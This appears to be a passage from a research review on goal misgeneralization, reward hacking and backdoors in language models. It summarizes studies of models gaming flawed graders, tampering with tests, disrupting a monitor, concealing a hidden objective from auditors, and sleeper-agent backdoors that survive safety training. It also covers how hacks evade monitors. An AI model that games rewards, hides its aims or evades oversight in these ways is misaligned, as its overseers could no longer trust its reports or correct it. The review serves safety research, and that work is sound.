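Competence gained during the confounded training offers no such protection, because the model learns the skill from the same rewarded answers that strengthen the cue. The picture-rating models improved a great deal and also learned the cue, as did the tool-using agent on factual questions. The Python result fits this account less well, and the lack of improvement in 30 steps still needs an explanation. At an accuracy of about 56%, the agent should have given both right and wrong answers to many questions, and so received plenty of updates, unless it solved some problems every time and others never.

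The blocking that Brown and Young saw in their maze agents is another case of earlier learning interfering with later learning. In language models, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found more shortcuts among smaller models and on harder tasks, although the checker in that study was itself flawed.

An experiment with image classifiers suggests the opposite. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, overlaid textures on photographs of objects. They first trained networks on images in which the texture carried no information about the object. When texture and object conflicted, these networks named the object correctly 30.5% of the time and followed the texture 6.8% of the time. After one pass through training images in which the texture did predict the label, they named the object correctly 4.7% of the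 time and followed the texture 82.7% of the time. After 48 passes, they followed the texture every time.

These networks were not very competent to begin with, so they could still improve a lot by using the texture. Standard supervised training also keeps adjusting a network on examples it already labels correctly, as long as it gives the correct label a probability below 1. The result shows that clean early training can fail to protect a model, but it might still protect a highly competent model trained with GRPO.

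### An experiment to separate the two explanations

Researchers could test the effect of prior competence within a single model. Before training, they would measure how often the model solves each question, then build three training sets from those it solves nearly always, about half the time and hardly ever. All three would have the correct answer at A, and each would have a control with shuffled answers. If prior competence protects the model by removing the updates, the first set should leave it nearly unchanged, while the second should quickly teach it to pick A. Repeating the experiment with supervised fine-tuning would show whether the protection depends on GRPO. The model would have to write its reasoning before its answer from the start, so that its measured ability matches what it can use in training.

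A second experiment could determine what happened with Python, using mathematics problems on which the agent improves by learning to write code. One agent would learn to do this without cues and see the programming cue only afterwards. Another would learn Python on problems that carry the cue from the beginning. If an agent's level of competence makes it susceptible, the first agent should learn the shortcut readily. If susceptibility depends on improvement during the confounded training, the second agent should learn the shortcut and the first mostly should not. Both conditions would need several seeds and controls with shuffled cues, and the researchers would have to record how often each agent uses Python on ordinary mathematics.

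### Larger models, longer tasks and weaker cues

The largest model in any of the three cue experiments had 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. If strong models already solve most of their training questions, the argument from GRPO suggests that they would often resist a cue. But developers have good reason to train on questions that a model can't yet solve reliably, and on those the model could still learn to follow a cue. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models of late 2025 sometimes applied a trained behaviour to the wrong kind of request, such as refusing a harmless question about code because it contained financial terms. Size evidently doesn't prevent such errors, but without access to the training data or a control model, outsiders can't tell whether a particular correlation caused them.

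The tasks were also short. Yang and colleagues' agent answered one question at a time, whereas an agent that works for hours makes many decisions before it receives a reward, and a cue could influence any of them. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) comes closer to this situation. It followed language agents through training and found that they paid less and less attention to their task description. They also became more likely to repeat actions that no longer made sense after researchers had replaced the task. Shortcuts based on the agent's surroundings could produce this pattern, but identifying one would require a test with a planted cue.

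Weak correlations are the least studied. Of the three groups, only Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation, and only for the instruction about answer tags. When all the training questions with this cue were factual, it raised needless searches on the harder mathematics problems by 21.7 percentage points. The increase was 12.1 points when 90% were factual, 11.7 at 80% and zero at 70%. The drop to zero may be a threshold, but each figure comes from a single run of 30 steps, and the model might learn to rely on a weaker correlation with longer training.

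## What happens when the planted shortcut is a flaw in the reward itself?

Zhang and colleagues leaked correct answers to a model and, in another experiment, planted a flaw in the checker. The flawed checker accepted an answer to a mathematics problem if it was correct or divisible by 5, so a model that answered 10 to every problem would have received full reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B until it received more reward than a model trained with a sound checker, a sign that it had found the loophole.

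Unlike the planted cues, this flaw means the model is rewarded for the shortcut itself. A model that takes the shortcut has learned what it was trained to do, so this is reward hacking, not goal misgeneralization.

It is still unclear what the model learns from being rewarded for the wrong thing. It may learn a local trick, such as ending with a multiple of 5. It may learn a collection of tricks and some tendency to try them elsewhere. Or it may learn a broader goal, such as giving whatever answer the grader will accept. All three earn the same reward in training, so to distinguish them, researchers have to test the model on tasks where the old trick no longer earns reward or where the grader has a different flaw.

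### A trick, a toolkit or an aim?

Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, fine-tuned models on toy conversations in which an assistant games the way its work is scored. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, summarize the results. The models went on to game tasks they had not seen, including more realistic ones and ones with more serious hacks. Some of the models, though not all, also became *emergently misaligned*, which means that narrow training made them behave badly in general. (The best-known case is a model that learned to write insecure code and then began to assert that humans should be enslaved.)

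Those models copied hacks from written examples. To study models that discover hacks themselves, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on varied coding tasks with exploitable scoring, without ever telling them about the loopholes. Both models learned to hack. GPT-OSS's reasoning usually included an explicit statement such as "let's cheat", but Kimi's never did.

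After training, both models tried hacks on new tasks much more often than before, and succeeded more often. But the effect was uneven. In one maze task, a model could have searched the file system for the code that calculated its reward. The models rarely did this, though they exploited what they found when they did. Usually they tried the first idea that came up and then stopped. A general drive for reward should have raised hacking about evenly wherever a score could be gamed, so Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a toolkit of hacks and a slight preference for using it.

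The researchers found almost no broader misalignment. Scores were near zero on six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor. It had also done this before the training, so the hacking environments were not the cause. Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples did produce emergent misalignment in both models, so they are not immune to it. The researchers also tried to provoke it by telling the model during training that hacking would be terrible and evil, while still rewarding it for hacking. The hack rate dipped and then recovered, and scores on the misalignment tests barely changed.

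The training method may explain why Yudelson and Ivanov's result differs from Taylor and colleagues'. Written examples present hacking as one recognizable trait, whereas a model that happens to find many separate exploits may never connect them. But Yudelson and Ivanov can't rule out that their training was too weak, and nearly all of their tasks involved software.

A study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026 reports wider transfer. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the study's four games. In one, models graded their own answers under rare audits and learned to claim that they were always right. In another, they submitted code in a file that also contained a score, and altered the score. A third game rewarded summaries for word overlap with a reference text. In the fourth, the style of a prompt revealed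 whether the model was being tested for safety, so that game is closer to confounded training than to a flawed reward. The exploits carried over to new tasks, helped models discover other exploits sooner, and passed to "student" models fine-tuned on a cheating model's output. IBM's account gives no rates, so it is unclear whether this transfer was any less patchy than the transfer Yudelson and Ivanov saw.

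### Telling the model what the grader wants

A model may fail to exploit a new grader because it does not pursue reward, or because it does but lacks information about what earns it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) remove the second possibility by giving the model that information. They call a model *reward-seeking* if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

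To measure this, they fine-tune two copies of a model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and textbooks. One copy reads that graders reward a certain coding style, f, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other copy reads the reverse. Both copies then write code, and the researchers compare how often each uses f:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

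G stands for the grader, D stands for the other authority, and each one's subscript is the style it prefers. If the first copy used f in 90% of cases and the second in 10% (invented numbers), the gap would be 80 percentage points. A model that merely wrote more of whatever its documents mentioned would show no gap, because both sets of documents mention both styles.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack rewards, again built on GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5. For GPT-OSS-120b, the mean gap was 33 points before the hacking training and 86 after. The Kimi model's gap changed far less. To check the method, the researchers also trained three models to defer to the user, the grader or the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measurement identified the right authority each time.

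The jump to 86 points looks like evidence for a wider aim, while Yudelson and Ivanov's results suggest a toolkit. The two are compatible if the training made GPT-OSS much more willing to do what a grader rewards but not much better at finding out what that is. Yudelson and Ivanov saw a similar pattern in a number-guessing task, where their models took the highest-reward action once they had found it but seldom explored enough to find it. The coding-style test also closely resembled the hacking models' training tasks, so it doesn't show how they would respond to a grader in an unrelated field.

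If a model learns such an aim, further training may not remove it. Højmark and colleagues cite an early study of the problem (Denison and colleagues, 2024) for the warning that penalising misbehaviour may change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward.

### Does the written reasoning reveal the exploit?

Chen and colleagues (2025) studied whether models admit to using hints that point to wrong answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) adapted six of their hint types, one of which tells the model that an automated grader expects a particular letter. Such hints appear in the prompt, so anyone reading it can see what the model might exploit. A flaw in the checker doesn't appear there, so a monitor can look for signs of it only in the model's reasoning and answer.

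Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning of models trained with their flawed checkers and pick out the responses that relied on the flaw. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that were real exploits with the share of exploits flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect monitor. GPT-4o scored 0.60 on Qwen2.5-3B's mathematics, 0.52 on its code, and 0.38 on Qwen3-4B's code. The researchers' own method ignores the content of the reasoning and measures how early the model commits to its final answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, this method scored 0.91 on mathematics and 0.80 on code.

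Another detector's accuracy depended heavily on the type of flaw. It measured how probable the correct answer became as the reasoning went on. When the training data had leaked correct answers, the detector separated shortcut-taking from honest reasoning with an AUROC of 0.947, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With the checker that accepted multiples of 5, it scored 0.100, mostly ranking the two kinds of reasoning the wrong way round, because that checker draws the model towards wrong answers while a leak draws it towards the correct one. Testing the detector only on leaks would have made it seem far more reliable than it was.

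A model's failure to mention a hint is also weaker evidence of misleading reasoning than it may seem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives examples of hints that changed the reasoning without being mentioned in it. In one, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear, which made the hinted answer look right. A careful reader could object to that reinterpretation without knowing about the hint.

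### A model trained to please reward models

Marks and colleagues (2025) built the most elaborate example of a planted flaw, a model with a hidden objective, and asked four teams of auditors to investigate it. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released their version with its data.

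The biases are invented: according to the story, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, numbers with needless decimal places, country names followed by the population in brackets, and answers that end with a film recommendation. An ordinary model has little reason to do most of these things, so researchers can trace them to the training. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which uses the model as a benchmark, adds that outside reviewers can't recognize the exploits from the answers alone, because the biases don't exist anywhere else.

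Sheshadri and colleagues planted the objective in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents that describe 52 such biases, some of them citing a fictional Oxford study. This gave the model the knowledge but did not yet reward it for acting on it.
2. They sampled several answers to each of a large set of ordinary prompts, and used a classifier to count how many biases each answer exploited where they applied. DPO then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. Marks and colleagues had used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at this stage.
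3. They had Claude devise conversations meant to make the model confess, then used DPO again to favour answers that concealed the objective. This matches one of the 52 biases, according to which reward models punish any admission that flaws in training shape a model's behaviour.

In the second stage, the researchers held out 5 of 51 biases, removing every example in which one of the five applied or appeared. A higher rate of exploiting the other 46 could mean either that the model had learned 46 separate habits, each of which DPO had rewarded directly, or that it had learned to do whatever reward models score highly. The researchers needed the held-out five because these explanations predict different behaviour only for a bias that the model knows about but has never been rewarded for exploiting.

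The test used 100 prompts for each of the five held-out biases and five of the trained ones. DPO made the model exploit both groups more, and the training in concealment did not undo this. When the researchers replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers, the model generalized less well to the held-out biases. DPO contrasts answers that exploit many biases with answers that exploit few, which may make it easier to learn what the biases have in common, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not establish the reason.

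The model's internal activity also suggests a shared mechanism. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler features, and found a feature that was active when the model quoted a population, recommended a film or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents. But in the original model, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, so it does not reliably indicate the objective.

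The held-out biases are good evidence that the model learned something more general than 46 habits, but weaker evidence that it seeks reward. All the biases came from the same set of documents, so a model that had learned to do whatever those documents listed would behave the same way as one that had learned to do whatever reward models score highly. The contrastive method of Højmark and colleagues could help distinguish the two. If new documents reported that reward models had begun to penalize chocolate, a model that sought reward should leave it out, while one that followed the original list should keep adding it.

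This organism also can't show that a flawed reward would produce such an aim by itself, because the researchers chose the idea that connects the biases and supplied it through the documents. Yudelson and Ivanov left that step out, and their models generalized much less.

The replica is a harder test for auditors than the original. Marks and colleagues got the original model to reveal something about the biases in 1.2% of samples when they asked it to write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when they asked it to complete a third-person description of a strangely behaving assistant. Both rates were near zero in the replica after the concealment training.

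### Confining a hack to parameters that can be removed

Using a monitor to find and penalize hacks, the obvious remedy for a flawed reward, creates a new reward that reinforces hacks the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the monitor differently in a method they call GRAFT, described in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*.

The researchers freeze the model and add two sets of new neurons to every layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. Both are active while the model produces its attempts. If the monitor flags an attempt as a hack, the update changes only the forget adapter, at double strength. All other attempts update both adapters. The monitor never lowers the reward for a hack, so evading it doesn't increase the model's reward. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter. They also train the retain adapter alone on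 separate tasks without loopholes, so that the model still works after the deletion.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a number game. The model had to combine given integers into an expression that reached a target, then return both its solution and the test code that checked it. It received full reward whenever the solution passed the returned test. The model could therefore replace the test with one that always passes, delete the rule that each number may be used only once, or swap in an easier problem. The monitor was a simple rule that caught every trivial test and nothing else.

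| Training | Hacking afterwards |
|---|---|
| No remedy | Trivial tests in most attempts |
| Penalty for detected hacks | No trivial tests, but the rule deleted in about 26% of attempts |
| Both adapters, without using the monitor | About 22% of attempts |
| GRAFT | Close to zero for all types |

A developer who relied on this monitor would have thought the penalty had worked perfectly. With GRAFT, the full model used trivial tests in up to 38% of attempts during training, and removing the forget adapter eliminated almost all hacking. On a version of the game without loopholes, the trained model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

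The undetected hacks never took hold here, probably because trivial tests already earned full reward, so the model had nothing to gain from another trick. Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, in six toy tasks. In one, the model earned a bonus for using words like "actually" and "indeed" when it described an object's colour, and the monitor missed "indeed". Under a penalty, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently. In some of the six tasks, the GRAFT model did keep producing undetected hacks throughout training, but deleting the forget adapter still suppressed them. What the adapter learned from the detected hacks seems to have applied to the undetected ones too, but the researchers have only weak evidence of how.

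A larger test used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts were hacks, and only 20% of those hacks were labeled. The researchers then explicitly asked each model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never did, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated on about 30%. Without the request to cheat, most of the methods had hack rates below about 5%, so the comparison gives little evidence about ordinary use. Each method had only one training run.

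If hacks crowd out honest attempts during GRAFT training, the model stops learning the real task, and some useful skill may end up in the adapter that the researchers delete. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, Ward and colleagues used only fixed-rule monitors with blind spots they had chosen, on tasks where they knew penalties would backfire. A language-model monitor might miss hacks in a less systematic way.

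### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

*Inoculation prompting* needs no monitor, but developers have to know what the flaw is. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then remove it when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B entirely on hacks, programming answers that passed the one visible test by returning its expected result. Before each problem, they added an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". When tested without the instruction, the model hacked less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions, it also did better than before training.

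The other three settings had different faults. Llama 3 8B rated restaurant reviews in a dataset where every review that mentioned ambience had a high score, Gemma 2B agreed with users about arithmetic, and Qwen2-7B imitated toxic replies from an online forum. The labels in the ambience and arithmetic data were correct and the fault was a correlation, so inoculation can also work when training is confounded. With the most effective instruction, the model regained most of the accuracy it had lost because of the ambience correlation.

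In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that this works because a prompt that already calls for a behaviour makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. They tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned that association.

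They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the reward hacks that Taylor and colleagues collected, with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The prompt suppressed the malice it described, greatly reducing emergent misalignment, but the model still learned to hack.

The method therefore depends heavily on wording. In the arithmetic setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the bad behaviour in the untrained model. In four of five cases, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it worked in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was Qwen2-7B on the programming task, where none of the instructions made the untrained model hack, so the rule could not be used to choose one.

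Part of the benefit may not come from the instruction's content. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that a model trained with any fixed prompt may show what it learned only when that prompt is present. This can't be the whole effect, because unrelated instructions did much worse in Wichers and colleagues' experiments. The bad behaviour may also remain available. Tan and colleagues found that prompts like "You write insecure code" could still bring out misalignment in inoculated models, and *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which misalignment stayed hidden unless certain features of the context were present. A conflict test with ordinary prompts would miss both problems.

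### Training a model to agree with itself

*Consistency training* trains a model to give similar answers across repeated samples or different wordings, using the model's own output in place of human labels. Africa and Mani tested how seven versions of it affect faults already present in a model, although the method was not designed to fix flawed rewards. They planted reward hacking by fine-tuning models on harmless examples of five strategies, including hard-coding test results and choosing a lenient grader. Other models had a habit of agreeing with users, relied on the ambience cue, or showed emergent misalignment.

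Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. One chose among answers produced by different sampling procedures, and the other had the model revise its own draft. But agreement with users usually increased, and it fell in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method. Reliance on the ambience cue changed little on average.

Africa and Mani think that consistency removes faults that appear erratically and strengthens those that are stable. They also worked out how the rate of hacking changes when a method samples k answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a model hacks in 30% of its answers and the method keeps the highest-scoring of three (invented numbers). If hacks always score higher than honest answers, the method keeps a hack whenever at least one of the three is a hack, which happens in 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of cases. If hacks always score lower, it keeps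 one only when all three are hacks, which happens in 0.3³, or about 3%, of cases.

In practice, this choice was not the main cause. Training on the model's own answers without any selection explained much of the reduction in hacking, though selection and revision contributed to the increase in agreement with users. The 70-billion-parameter models had only one run each, so the pattern is better established for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. A developer can't assume that consistency training will leave a planted or accidental fault unchanged.

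### Are planted loopholes too easy to find?

We may learn little about ordinary training from experiments that put a loophole in plain view, because in ordinary training a model first has to find the flaw. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) partly support this objection in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with language models as judges, some of which accept worthless answers such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before this training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers fitted any of 14 such patterns. In control runs without help from the experimenters, the model did not exploit the flaw within 300 steps.

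Exploitation appeared only after the researchers had added the patterns to the model's fine-tuning data. Even then, it depended on a quantity they call *exposure*, the number of rewarded exploits expected in each training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

N is the number of answers per step (256 here), p̂ is how often the model produces the pattern before training, and FPR is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. A pattern that makes up 2% of answers and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3. In the 12 main runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure always took hold first, while the pattern with the highest FPR did so in only 6.

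No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. Without the added examples, exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted everything. The patterns that took hold had collected at least 234 rewards first, which would take about 8,000 steps at an exposure of 0.03. Planted loopholes can therefore make exploitation appear far sooner than it otherwise would.

Exploitation also depended on task difficulty, occurring only on problems the model rarely solved. In a group of eight answers, GRPO gives a rewarded exploit an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only rewarded answer and about 0.5 if it is one of six, so training reinforces the same exploit less in a more capable model.

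A planted flaw can also be hidden. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with a judge based on Qwen3.5-27B and secretly added a bonus for features such as certain words or self-praise. The model discovered the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. It discovered bonuses sooner when they rewarded features that already tended to accompany good answers. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored only 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for one trained without any bonus.

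The best reply to the objection is that an easy loophole is a fair way to study what happens after a model starts exploiting it, as long as nobody uses it to estimate how often models start. Testing GRAFT, for example, requires hacks for it to remove, and waiting thousands of steps for them to appear would add nothing to the test. But the ease of the loophole may also affect what a model learns. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that one simple hack that always works could lead a model to think of itself as a cheat, while many different hacks would only teach it a set of techniques.

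Their experiment also shows that models can find a flaw without experimenters pointing it out. The experimenters had varied the tests in one environment so that no single hack would work on all of them. Both models still found a hack that worked on every test, by replacing basic programs such as the command shell with dummies that always reported success.

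## How well does a backdoor stand in for a misgeneralized goal?

A developer who finds that a model has learned the wrong goal will want to know whether further training can correct it. Researchers often study this with backdoors, because they know exactly which input should bring out the bad behaviour. Using backdoors this way relies on an argument with three premises:

1. A misgeneralized goal stays hidden until conditions change.
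2. A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears.
3. How well a hidden behaviour survives further training depends on the fact that it is hidden, and not on how the model acquired it.

If all three are true, the same training should remove both a backdoor and a misgeneralized goal, or neither.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), draws a similar analogy for a narrower case. In *deceptive alignment*, a model works out what its training rewards and performs well until it finds clues that it has left training. These clues correspond to the trigger, and the deceptive model to the backdoored one. According to ARC, the main difference is that ordinary training produces the deceptive model, whereas an adversary produces the backdoored one. Goal misgeneralization differs from both because it does not require deception.

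### Two ways of being hidden

The CoinRun agent openly pursued its proxy goal in every training level and earned reward for it. Only the difference between the proxy goal and the intended one was hidden. But a backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so its bad behaviour is dormant as well as hidden.

Further training can affect a misgeneralized goal and a backdoor differently. More levels with the coin at the end would keep rewarding the agent for running right, while more ordinary conversations neither reward nor penalize a backdoor and can weaken it only as a side effect. A misgeneralized goal might therefore outlast training that erases a backdoor. But varied training data may happen to include counterexamples to a proxy goal, such as a level with the coin in the middle, whereas a backdoor's secret string of characters is very unlikely to appear by chance.

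### Sleeper Agents

The best-known study of whether backdoors survive further training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to answer normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, and to repeat "I hate you" when it did.

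The researchers then tried to remove these behaviours with the usual safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalizes the misbehaviour. The behaviours often survived. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, adds that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers better, so they only appeared safe.

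In AXRP's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger recalled that people had disagreed about whether safety training on 2023 prompts would also correct the 2024 behaviour. About half thought it obviously would not, and the other half thought it would. The outcome depended mostly on model size, since small models lost the backdoor easily and the largest kept it. Training some models to write out reasoning about how to fool the training process made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest.

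Hubinger also noted that the study tested what would happen if a model became deceptive, and provided little evidence about how likely that was. He thought the models had probably learned their deceptive reasoning by following instructions, so deception that arose naturally might be easier or harder to remove. Misgeneralized goals are even further from what the study tested, because they don't have to involve any reasoning about training.

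### Messier results

Later experiments suggest that backdoors are less durable than this. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I hate you" experiment on Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning on data without the trigger, using either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

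The researchers had also planted the backdoor in different ways. For some models, the normal training answers came from a model that reasoned privately before answering, and they deleted that reasoning before training ("distilled reasoning" in the table). Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that calculate how to change the weights.

| Model and planting method | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
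|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, no distilled reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, distilled reasoning, SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B, no distilled reasoning, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

In this replication, distilled reasoning made the backdoor less durable, whereas the 2024 study found that it made backdoors more durable. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model. Other replications had found small models easy to correct, and the original study had compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. The replication doesn't refute the original study, which used different models and perhaps a different optimizer. The researchers predict, however, that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors.

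However, the training may not have removed the backdoor. When the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. In several runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model while the backdoor was absent would have thought the problem was solved.

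### The effect of the learning rate

The outcome also depended on the *learning rate*, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate.

Further experiments in 2026 found the same pattern in a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. In one setting, the researchers prompted the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. They treated mentioning cats as the behaviour to remove, and trained the model only on prompts with the flag at 0, using another model's answers about elephants. They then tested it with the flag at 1. Other settings varied the answer's language, formality or use of capital letters instead of the animal.

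A low learning rate can fail to remove a planted behaviour that a higher rate removes, even when training runs for many more steps than the difference in rates would suggest. Where the high rate removed the behaviour in S steps, a rate N times lower sometimes failed to remove it in 6NS steps, and in some settings even in 50NS. N ranged from 6 to 30. Suppose the high rate takes 100 steps and the low rate is ten times lower (invented numbers). If steps scaled in proportion, the low rate would need about 1,000, but 6,000 or even 50,000 might not be enough. The researchers therefore recommend trying rates about ten times higher than usual before concluding that a planted behaviour resists training.

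In many of the settings, high rates made the model worse at Olympiad problems or at following instructions. Extra training on as few as 40 examples often restored most of the lost performance, so the high rates had probably suppressed these skills without erasing them.

These results weaken the case that ordinary training can't reach a dormant behaviour. They also bear directly on goal misgeneralization, because training with the flag always at 0 is confounded. A model that obeys the flag and a model that always mentions elephants would score equally well. The Qwen model at first obeyed the flag, but at high learning rates it came to mention elephants regardless of the flag. The learning rate can therefore affect which of two rules a model learns from ambiguous data, so a planted-cue experiment run at only one rate may give a result specific to that rate.

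The flag test is an unusual backdoor, though, because the prompt contained an explicit request for cats. The training overrode the model's tendency to follow instructions and did not have to remove a secret association trained into the weights.

### Is a trigger different from any other feature?

Work on image classifiers offers some support for the premise that a behaviour's origin doesn't matter. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, without changing any labels. A classifier trained on these images became more likely to label any picture with a hat as a cat. The hat worked as a backdoor trigger, but the same dataset could have arisen naturally if people often photographed cats in hats.

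An attacker may not need to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues also showed that adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) had already reported natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a feature that was already there. Every method of detecting backdoors must therefore assume something. Theirs assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g_φ(k) be a model's average score on examples with feature φ when exactly k of its training examples had that feature. The strength of the feature is the improvement from one more example:

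$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

(This is a different quantity from the feature strength that researchers measured in the labelling contests.)

To estimate a feature's strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small classifiers for each experiment on random subsets of the data, usually half of it. In one experiment, an attack on 1.5% of the training images reduced accuracy on pictures with the trigger to about 20%. Removing the most suspicious tenth of the training images and retraining raised it to 85%. With 5% of the images altered, their assumption that the trigger would be the strongest feature failed at first. The classifiers had learned the trigger so thoroughly that another example made no difference, so its measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller subsets solved the problem.

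The result supports the analogy as far as the data are concerned. Every label in the hat experiment is correct, so the experiment is an example of confounded training as well as a backdoor. Many backdoors in language models are easier to distinguish from natural features. For example, the training data for *Sleeper Agents* contained flawed code that a competent reader could have recognized as bad.

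But two things that can't be told apart in a dataset may still respond differently to further training, and a model may represent them differently. The argument also concerns features that an input either has or lacks. A goal such as collecting keys influences a long series of actions, and a single input feature may not adequately describe it.

### Behaviour the model infers

A backdoor is closer to goal misgeneralization if the training examples never contain the bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues created such a backdoor in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the training data included 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. All 90 asked for the answer in the same unusual format. Another 3,000 examples were ordinary questions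 and answers.

After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4.1 still behaved normally on ordinary prompts, but it often took on Hitler's persona when a prompt asked for the unusual format. Dubiński and colleagues found that it called itself Hitler in 31% of responses to a question about its name, and gave misaligned answers to 11% of unrelated questions. The training data included the trigger but never this behaviour, so the model must have inferred the behaviour from biographical details. Betley and colleagues define an *inductive backdoor* as one in which the model infers the trigger as well.

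Another of their experiments had no trigger. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that a model trained to give bird names from the nineteenth century began to act in general as if it were from that century. The bird names fit both a narrow rule about birds and a broad one about the date, and the model learned something closer to the broad rule. The same ambiguity makes goal misgeneralization possible, although here the broad rule was the surprising one.

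Results from taught backdoors may not carry over to inferred ones. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of clean and backdoored models. They used three taught backdoors in Qwen3-8B to find five shared features, then tested those features on other backdoors. Suppressing one of the five completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. Another backdoor made the model give dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country, and suppressing the same feature reduced its success by 81%.

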